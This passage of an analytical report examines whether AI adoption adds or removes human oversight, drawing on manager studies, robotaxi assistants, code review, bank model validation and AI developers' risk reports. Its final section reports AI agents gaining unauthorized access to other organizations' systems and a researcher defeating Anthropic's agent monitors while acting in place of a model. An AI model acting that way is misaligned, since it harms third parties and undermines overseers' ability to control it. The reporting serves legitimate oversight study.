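Inexperienced employees also do some of the checking. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how staff use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations. Its data on job titles covered 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations, six months after each adopted the product. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior employees did, so the first person to see an AI answer often has little experience of recognizing a wrong one. However, message counts don't show what people did with the answers, and beginners may use the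 system mostly for simple drafts.

Chatterji and colleagues also cite evidence from one firm that intensive AI use can shift people's work towards supervising and evaluating AI output. These employees do this validation as part of their ordinary jobs, so their firm could add thousands of hours of it without advertising a post or changing a job title.

Having fewer middle managers may make it harder to choose future managers. Devigili and colleagues argue that firms will have fewer candidates for promotion, and that executives will find it harder to judge candidates' abilities when AI does part of their work. This is a prediction, since the study did not follow anyone's career.

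### Why the results differ

| Study | Period | Record of managers | Measure of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alekseeva and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Job postings | AI skills in postings | Higher share of vacancies |
| Babina and colleagues | 2010–2018 | Résumés | Growth in AI-skilled staff | Lower share of staff |
| Devigili and colleagues | 2021–2023 | Job postings | Industry exposure to language models | Fewer vacancies relative to other jobs |
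| Kim and Koning | Startups of 2020–2024 | Workforce records | Company built around AI | Lower share of staff |

One possible cause is the difference between vacancies and the number of staff employed. Suppose a firm has 200 managers and wants 190 by the end of the year. It advertises 20 posts if 30 managers leave, and 40 if 50 leave. Vacancies double, although the firm ends the year with 190 managers either way. Managers' share of all vacancies also rises, unless the firm advertises more of its other jobs.

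AI adopters may have this kind of turnover. Alekseeva and colleagues found that adopters wanted managers with different skills, and a firm that replaces budget planners with people who can manage stakeholders will post many vacancies without necessarily employing more managers. This could well explain why Alekseeva's results differ from Babina's, even though both studied American firms over much of the same decade.

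Babina and colleagues had job postings for many of the firms in their résumé data, but used them only to study education, experience and skills. Counting the managerial vacancies there would test the explanation directly. If managerial vacancies rose where managers' share of staff fell, turnover would be the likely reason.

The difference between counting vacancies and counting staff can't explain all of the disagreement between studies, because Devigili and colleagues also used job postings and found fewer managerial vacancies. The kind of AI may also matter. Before 2022, a firm that wanted AI usually had to build or adapt a prediction system, which took engineers, data and someone to coordinate them. ChatGPT was released as a finished product, so adopting it may not create the management posts that those earlier projects did.

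One of Devigili's checks weakens this explanation. The researchers repeated their analysis with a broader measure of exposure to AI, which included image recognition, speech recognition and game playing. Demand for monitoring skills fell by about 24%, almost the same as before, and demand for handling exceptions fell by 17%. Only the drop in demand for communication and coordination skills disappeared. The decline in monitoring may therefore have little to do with language models in particular.

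Alekseeva and Babina both mostly studied the years before generative AI, so the kind of AI can't explain their disagreement either. Xu and colleagues predict that spans of control first contract and then widen. Alekseeva's results followed by Devigili's would fit that sequence, but Babina found a smaller share of managers in the early period too.

Alekseeva also studied adoption, while Devigili studied exposure. Alekseeva's adopters were hiring people with AI skills, but some of Devigili's exposed companies may not have used AI at all. A bank that expects AI to reduce supervision may stop advertising for supervisors before it installs a system, but may need managers to run the project once installation begins. This could explain part of the gap between the two studies' findings, though neither tested it.

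The choice of comparison can produce opposite trends within one study. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* reports that employers in occupations highly exposed to AI want management and business skills most, and that demand for these skills has risen there. But when the OECD followed a panel of establishments over time, it found signs that demand was beginning to fall. Highly exposed occupations may have needed more management skills for reasons other than AI, and following the same workplaces makes those reasons easier to rule out.

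Babina studied established companies and Kim and Koning studied startups, but both found relatively fewer managers at firms that used AI. A firm's age therefore explains little about the direction of the difference, though it may affect the size. In Babina's study, one standard deviation more AI investment lowered managers' share of staff by about 5% of its original level, compared with 15% at AI-native startups. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because building a company around AI is a much bigger step than investing somewhat more in it than other firms do.

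Because the researchers classified jobs differently, they could reach conflicting results even about the same department. At the hypothetical insurer, team leaders' share of the claims department fell from 8.9% to 8.2% after the AI system was introduced. Babina's method would put the validators in the junior band with the handlers and record a flatter department, even though a larger share of its people now direct or check others.

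Devigili's method would find fewer postings that list monitoring skills, because the insurer no longer needs to replace most of its team leaders. It would not count the validators, because they monitor a system. If the insurer advertised the five new posts as "AI quality managers", Alekseeva's method might record more demand for managers. All three results would be correct, but only the last would reflect the added oversight, because the new job title includes the word "managers".

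The evidence for flatter line management is therefore stronger than the evidence against it. Babina's study measured actual staff and included the best test of causation, and the startup data are consistent with its results. Alekseeva's finding still matters because it covers a longer period and suggests that firms need different managers when they adopt AI. None of the four studies shows whether oversight functions grew or shrank.

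### Counts of AI oversight jobs

Job postings suggest that dedicated AI oversight jobs are rare but becoming more common. The recruitment site Indeed searched postings for mentions of responsible AI, meaning the ethical and safe use of the technology. Onrec's *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise* reports that the share of AI-related postings with these mentions rose from nearly zero in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025, on average across 22 countries. The Netherlands had the highest share at 1.7%, followed by the UK at 1.2%.

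CBS News cites a Brookings count of more than 80,000 job postings in 2025 that mentioned generative AI skills. If 0.9% of 80,000 postings mentioned responsible AI, that would be about 720. This is only a rough illustration, because Brookings and Indeed counted different sets of postings.

Searching job ads for the phrase "responsible AI" can both overcount and undercount oversight jobs. An employer may use the phrase to describe its values in an ad for a programmer, while a bank advertising for a "model validator" or a software company advertising for an "evaluation engineer" may not use it at all. The Indeed figure therefore doesn't show how many people test or audit AI systems.

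*Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) looked instead at an existing profession. It analysed 1,143 US postings for privacy jobs and found AI-related language in 51% of them. The language appeared across legal, compliance and governance work rather than in a separate group of AI jobs. Employers seem to be adding AI governance to privacy staff's existing work, much as EIOPA expects European insurers to use their existing compliance, audit and actuarial functions.

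The 51% figure doesn't measure how much oversight these people do. A job posting might require a privacy lawyer to approve every new AI system, or just to know the relevant law. The study also can't show a trend, because it describes only how employers define the jobs now. To measure the added oversight, a researcher would have to ask the staff how they spend their time. If ten privacy officers each spend a tenth of the week reviewing AI systems, their firm has the equivalent of one full-time AI overseer, but a search of its job titles wouldn't find one.

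## Company cases: robotaxis, software review, banks and firms that cut managers

Company records can contain details about oversight that job postings and résumés leave out, such as how many cars one remote assistant supports or how often a programmer approves a colleague's work without comment. These figures need careful interpretation because companies often publish how many staff they have but not how many decisions those staff check, or the reverse.

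### Remote assistants for robotaxis

When a driverless taxi meets a blocked lane, a worker in a remote centre can advise it. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that the workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. If all of them had been helping to drive the cars, automation would have saved very little labour.

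Gizmodo reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, largely confirmed the story, but Cruise had only about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, so most of the workers in the story must have had other jobs. Each car was in contact with an assistant 2% to 4% of the time. An assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift, leaving the rest in reserve for when several cars needed help at once.

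More recently, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

| | People counted | Cars counted | Cars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | All operations staff | Fleet | 0.7 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Remote assistants | Driverless cars | 15–20 |
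| Waymo, February 2026 | Assistants on duty | Whole fleet | 43 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | Assistants on duty | Moving cars, if they average 25 mph | 14 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | Assistants on duty | Moving cars, if they average 15 mph | 23 |

The last two rows are estimates. In a forum thread by xnx (2026), jefftk objected that Waymo had compared the staff on duty with every car it owns, including parked ones. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 57,000 miles for each assistant on duty. A car driving day and night at 25 mph would cover about 4,200 miles a week, so each assistant would support the equivalent of 14 moving cars. City traffic is usually slower, and at 15 mph the same mileage would take 23 cars.

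The apparent rise from 0.7 cars per person to 43 therefore comes mostly from counting different people and different cars. On the closest comparison, Waymo's assistants in 2026 supported about as many cars per person as Cruise's did in 2023. Waymo also employs more assistants than the 70 on duty, but it has not disclosed the total (Hawkins, 2026). If each works 40 hours a week, keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 300 people.

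Robotaxi companies may still need fewer assistants per car over time. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that better software had materially reduced requests per mile, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. A larger fleet also needs proportionally fewer spare assistants, because random bursts of requests tend to even out when all the assistants work as one pool. But Waymo gave no request rates. All seven companies Markey questioned refused to say how often people intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

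Waymo's assistants answer questions, such as whether a car is clean or empty, and suggest paths around obstacles, but they do not watch the cars drive. A more senior team in the United States responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice, which it can reject. Tesla gives its operators more power. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

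These assistants settle exceptions, like the invented insurer's handlers, so they are closer to Garicano's experts than to overseers. The oversight is the checking of the assistants' own work. At Tesla, team leads audit randomly chosen help requests and take operators off duty for coaching if an audit shows a gap in the operator's knowledge. Waymo relies partly on the car's software to check the human's advice, whereas usually a human checks the software. That check can fail. The Markey report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

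Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, a post that conventional taxi companies don't have. This supports the claim that automation creates new posts, but not that it adds oversight to each decision, because nobody reviews the car's ordinary driving.

Waymo's next staffing count will be better evidence of the trend than any comparison with Cruise. A May recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, covered 3,791 Waymo driving systems. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October. That would be 57 cars for each of February's 70 assistants, but Waymo may have hired more since. At February's ratio, the planned 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. With only 70, each would support 286 cars.

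### Programmers as reviewers

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it. Code review is a layer of oversight, but few reviewers are managers or full-time checkers. Most are programmers who would otherwise be writing code. When AI tools help their colleagues write faster, reviewers get more pull requests, but the number of people who know the program well enough to judge them may hardly change.

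*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The June 2021 trial version supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. Microsoft employees had early access, so the study used 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft. It compared projects in supported languages with those in other languages for a year before and a year after the launch.

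Projects in the supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests, and rework rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests. The extra code came from people who had previously contributed the least, who made 43.5% more commits (saved changes to the code). The most active quarter of contributors made 19% fewer commits but reviewed 6.5% more pull requests.

The increase in reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole fall in experienced contributors' own output. Before Copilot, each of them made an average of 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. The researchers estimate that Copilot increased annual reviews by about ten and reduced commits by 164. Ten reviews are unlikely to take as long as 164 commits, so something else may have changed too, such as contributors making fewer but larger commits. The researchers also could not see which individuals used Copilot. An earlier title, which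 said only that AI "may" decrease productivity, fits the evidence better.

In 2021, Copilot completed lines of code, but current tools can write an entire pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company had roughly met that goal by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests had a label attributing them to AI. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

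| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. As at the invented insurer, total oversight increased while oversight per decision fell. Much of the added human review was also light. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read those pull requests carefully, but an approval without comment is not evidence that they did.

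Code reviewers describe the same pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Since AI-assisted programming arrived, 56% had found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% had found it easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. About half also reported more often meeting code authors who could not explain or justify a change, so the reviewer had to work out what the code was for as well as whether it worked.

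Data from Faros AI, a vendor, suggest that other companies have the same bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros's analysis of more than 10,000 developers, in which teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them. Those teams may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

### When AI reviews the code

The company that He and colleagues studied used AI reviewers to close most of the gap, with no obvious rise in faulty code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. This is encouraging evidence that AI review can substitute for human review, but programmers only reverse a change for faults they have found. The figures would not include a security hole that nobody has exploited, or a design that will be hard to change next year.

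Newman and colleagues found less relief for human reviewers. Of the developers surveyed, 82% had used AI for review, and most of those asked thought it had improved the speed and quality of their work. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to seek help from AI.

AI review also creates work. Among respondents asked how they dealt with AI comments on pull requests, 89% checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. People also still had to consider matters the AI was less able to judge, such as design and intent, and 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards these. An AI reviewer can detect that a function will crash on an empty list, for example, but may have no information about the team's plan to delete the function next month.

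In public software projects, many AI-written changes have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a recorded review involving a person. People probably read more of them than that, because maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a comment.

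Studies of public software projects disagree about the trend in human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects merging all their agent-written pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review of open-source AI research software became less common as evidence of automation increased. For the accounts that submitted the most, the review rate fell below 30%.

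*3100 Opinions* gives every project equal weight, while *Comprehension Audits* pools all the pull requests, so the busiest accounts influence its results most. When *Comprehension Audits* weights by contributor instead, the gap in review rates between pull requests with and without detected AI use disappears. Both trends could therefore be real if most projects are introducing some review while a few prolific accounts merge a growing volume of code that nobody else reads.

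Organizations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from the Debian project require human review of every change. The developers they surveyed favoured moving some of the checking back to the code's author, who would fix the problems found by an AI review before asking a colleague to look. This saves the reviewer time but gives the author more checking to do, and a count of reviewers would not include that work.

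The shift to AI review may also affect who can review code in the future. Code review has long been a way for experienced programmers to teach newer ones, but 62% of respondents said it now felt less like mentoring. One interviewee described being a pass-through to language models, because the code's author just gave their review comments to an AI tool.

### A disputed rule at Amazon

Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours in March 2026. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. If the report is right, Amazon added a layer of oversight in response to AI.

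Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says none of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also denied to Fortune that junior engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. However, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, from which someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes", according to Fortune (2026).

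The published accounts do not make clear whether the note described a rule, a proposal or a practice in some teams, so Amazon is poor evidence that AI adds layers of oversight. If the rule did exist, it would have added a layer without adding staff. The code review studies suggest that many senior engineers have little time to spare, so a mandatory sign-off could easily become another silent approval.

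### Three checks on a bank's models

Banks were building separate oversight of prediction systems long before generative AI. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and estimate losses. The guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, described three checks, each of which depends on the one before.

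The bank starts with an inventory of its models that records what each is for and where it should not be used. Without one, the bank may never check a model that somebody built in a spreadsheet. Next, people who neither built the model nor depend on it validate it by testing whether its assumptions make sense and whether its predictions match what later happened. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", which requires validators with enough expertise to find a fault and enough influence to get it corrected. Internal auditors then examine whether the inventory is complete and the validators are doing their job, without repeating the validation.

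This arrangement is the clearest example of added layers among the company cases, and it shows how a firm can add them without reviewing individual decisions. Suppose a bank has 600 models, validates each one every two years and spends eight weeks on each validation. The 300 validations a year take 2,400 weeks of work, or about 53 full-time validators at 45 working weeks each. The bank needs the same number of validators whether its models make one million decisions a year or a hundred million, so validation per decision falls as lending grows, even if the process is just as strict.

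SR 11-7 didn't specify how many validators banks should employ, and banks don't have to publish the number. Outsiders can therefore describe the three checks in detail but can't easily track how many people carry them out over time, although they can for the software company's reviewers.

### Regulation or uncertainty?

The banks' own need for information could explain much of this structure. A lender may not discover for years that its model underestimates defaults, and by then it has made the loans. Galbraith's theory would predict substantial oversight for errors that are large and slow to appear, even without a regulator.

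Regulation probably explains why oversight takes such a similar form at different banks. Insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms that SR 11-7 did not cover also based their own frameworks on it because it was the most concrete document available, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). These firms may have found it a useful solution to a real problem, or they may have copied banks to look responsible, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect.

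A change in the guidance may help separate these explanations. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced SR 11-7. The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RiskTemplate puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion and says the definition of a model has also narrowed. The agencies also withdrew older documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

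Banks also face less pressure to comply, since the FDIC stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). If a bank with $10 billion in assets now cuts its validation team while its models stay the same, regulation was probably the main reason for the team's size. If the narrower definition removed 200 of the hypothetical bank's 600 models from its inventory, the same schedule would need 36 validators instead of 53, although the models would be no more reliable.

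If a bank keeps its validation team, its reasons would be harder to infer. It may value the checks, or it may expect further action from regulators. RiskTemplate advises banks to prepare for separate guidance on AI. Managers may also worry that closing an established department would look reckless. The team's work would be better evidence. A bank that concentrated its validators on the models with the largest possible losses would more plausibly be responding to uncertainty than one that kept filling in the old forms.

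The revised model risk guidance for banks excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a conventional credit model but not a newer, less predictable system that drafts advice to customers. This difference offers another test of whether uncertainty or regulation drives oversight. If uncertainty does, banks would check the newer system at least as thoroughly as the credit model, but if regulation does, they would check it less until new guidance arrives.

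### Block's attempt to remove middle management

Block is the best-known case of a company trying to cut managers with AI. Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha want to replace its middle managers with a "world model", a picture of the company and its customers' behaviour that AI maintains. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) describes the aim as letting frontline employees use their own judgment where AI cannot. Dorsey also wants to reduce the company to three roles, according to Sequoia's podcast episode *Jack Dorsey*.

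Block's layoffs came in February 2026, before the essay appeared on March 31. Dorsey said the company was not in trouble, and SavvyMonk reports that its gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, up 24% from a year earlier. Financial distress is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Block may still have hired more people than it needed. Botha is Block's lead independent director, so he and Dorsey both had an interest in presenting the cuts as a sound new design.

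A company can cut 40% of its staff without becoming flatter. If Block went from about 10,000 people to 6,000 and managers left at the same rate as everyone else, the average manager would have as many direct reports as before. With eight direct reports per manager, a company of either size needs five levels below the chief executive, because four levels can hold at most about 4,700 people and five can hold more than 37,000.

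Removing permanent middle management is a much larger change. To have only one level between Dorsey and everyone else, a company of 6,000 would need about 77 people reporting to him and 77 reporting to each of them. In Farach's model, a manager with eight subordinates can give each one 12.5% of the working day, while a manager with 77 can give each only 1.3%, or about six minutes. AI would have to take over about nine-tenths of the coordination that each subordinate now requires. Block may make a less extreme change by using temporary project leaders or letting senior staff guide others informally, but those people would still be doing some of the managers' work.

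Public accounts of Block focus on the cut and the plan, and say little about how the smaller company makes decisions. Its profits can't show whether the remaining staff can coordinate, because cutting 4,000 salaries raises profit for a while either way, and the effects of poor coordination may appear only when a product arrives late or a fault goes unnoticed. Better measures would include how many people report to each leader, how long teams take to resolve disputes with each other, and whether Block later hires managers under other titles.

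Block's case therefore shows that executives can decide to cut staff and managers because they expect AI to coordinate the work, but it is too early to tell whether this way of organizing the company succeeds.

The case is even weaker as evidence about oversight. A bank's validator needs authority to challenge a model, and a payments company needs people who can stop suspicious transactions. Yet Torniai, in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, reads the essay as claiming that hierarchy was never about authority in the abstract.

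### How selected cases mislead

Most of these cases became widely known through dramatic events, such as Cruise's suspension of its service, an outage at Amazon and very large layoffs at Block. A firm that removes one manager and adds two part-time validators is unlikely to make the news, even if thousands of firms do the same. Famous cases are therefore weak evidence of how often AI adds or removes oversight.

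Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, and two months later newspapers reported the disputed sign-off rule. Writers could cite the layoffs as evidence that organizations are getting leaner, or the rule as evidence that they are adding approval layers, but neither report shows how Amazon's total oversight changed.

Companies' own disclosures are also selective. Waymo's, for example, omit request rates. The record that He and colleagues examined was less selective, because it covered nearly 200,000 pull requests instead of a few examples. But the company was unusual. It was enthusiastic about AI, had many new projects and did not limit what its developers spent on the tools, so He and colleagues treat its productivity gain as an upper bound. Its review process was also still changing when the data ended, as the company had begun to approve some pull requests automatically.

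A fairer sample would include firms chosen before anyone knew how their staffing would change. A robotaxi regulator could require every operator to report assistants on duty, cars in motion and requests per thousand miles. Banking supervisors could record the number of models and validators at banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold. Collected each year, these counts would show whether firms needed fewer people because their systems had improved or because the firms were checking less.

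## How AI developers oversee their own systems

AI developers are a demanding test of whether deploying AI adds oversight, because they have strong reasons both to automate their checks and to keep people involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, writes a "large majority" of the code that enters the company's production systems. AI developers also have the most capable models for checking other models' work, including some they have not released, so they are better placed than anyone else to replace human overseers with software.

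AI developers' mistakes could do far more damage than a wrongly paid insurance claim, since the dangers they plan for include biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. Other people would bear much of that damage, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A developer may therefore spend less on checks than the public would want.

### What models check and what people decide

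Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do and how it behaves, sometimes with outside help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. METR (2026) judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects that take several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities.

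After testing a system, developers have to decide what the evidence means. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, covering released models and the riskier internal ones. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

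Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board, normally learn of that decision afterwards. Both must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

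Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and advises executives, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a review of the safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is manageable, before the company releases a model that has reached certain danger thresholds. The review also applies to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

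AI developers use models for much of the daily checking of their internal agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built from its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, which reads coding agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists automated monitoring of internal use, a review before each internal deployment, and Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for troubling behaviour by employees or models.

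| Check | What models do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Attempt the tasks | Choose tests, interpret results, approve release |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Read sessions and flag suspicious ones | Investigate the flagged sessions |
| Anthropic's risk report | Claude reviews the assessment | Experts draft it and executives approve it |
| Board-level oversight | No formal role | Receive decisions, and approve some of them |

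People in this arrangement review few of the AI agents' individual actions. They mostly decide what to test, what to do about a flagged session and whether the overall evidence is good enough. This resembles how banks validate models, except that an AI model does most of the routine checking.

### One risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic has published risk assessments with reviews since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial version released with one review by Anthropic colleagues and another by METR. The August 2026 report shows what each further check can add. Its section on misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, has an argument with three main parts: the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would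 probably limit the harm if some misalignment existed.

Writing the report made Anthropic state an overall judgment of risk and disclose some failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". The same article says that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, that unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them. In both cases, an automated check existed but did not cover all the work it should have.

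METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples they saw that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

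The review left Anthropic's conclusion in place but changed the reason for believing it. The reason matters for the next model because an effective safeguard might also restrain a somewhat more capable model, whereas an argument from limited capabilities fails once a model overcomes those limits. METR's tests in June had already failed to find the upper limit of the capabilities of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers.

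The review could not have delayed those models because it appeared more than two months after the report, and 97 days after July 15, the latest date the report covers. METR also had no power over the decision. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review added oversight to an existing check and could inform only the next decision.

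Outside reviewers can still find errors that insiders miss. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Part of the evidence was an employee survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR nevertheless agreed with the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

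METR saw much more information for its next assessments, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on expected rather than observed progress. The timing does not show that METR's work caused the announcement.

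The announcement could make outside review compulsory. Anthropic's July policy requires such review when a report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and omits too much for the public to judge its conclusions. If Anthropic keeps that rule, improvements in its models will have led to an added layer of human oversight, the opposite of what happens with the tax firm's specialists as its system improves.

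Greater access let METR learn more about Anthropic, but outsiders still have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started and that the company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

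The terms are better for the evaluators than those of the October review. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave them laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and the design of its models. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

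In earlier work, described in a June progress report, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches for severe misbehaviour by agents (METR, 2026). This test could not have been run from Anthropic's documents alone. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher defeated existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitoring their working notes would expose their plans.

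Preparing records for outside reviewers can also reveal problems before the review begins. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which found no other incidents as serious.

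In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legally requiring evaluators inside leading AI companies, mandating risk assessments, and giving the government power to block risky training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators in the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Both proposals have an advantage over Anthropic's present arrangement because a company could not end a legal requirement when it became inconvenient.

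Critics doubt that METR's presence provides much oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison misleading because a bank supervisor acts for a government that can compel the bank to change.

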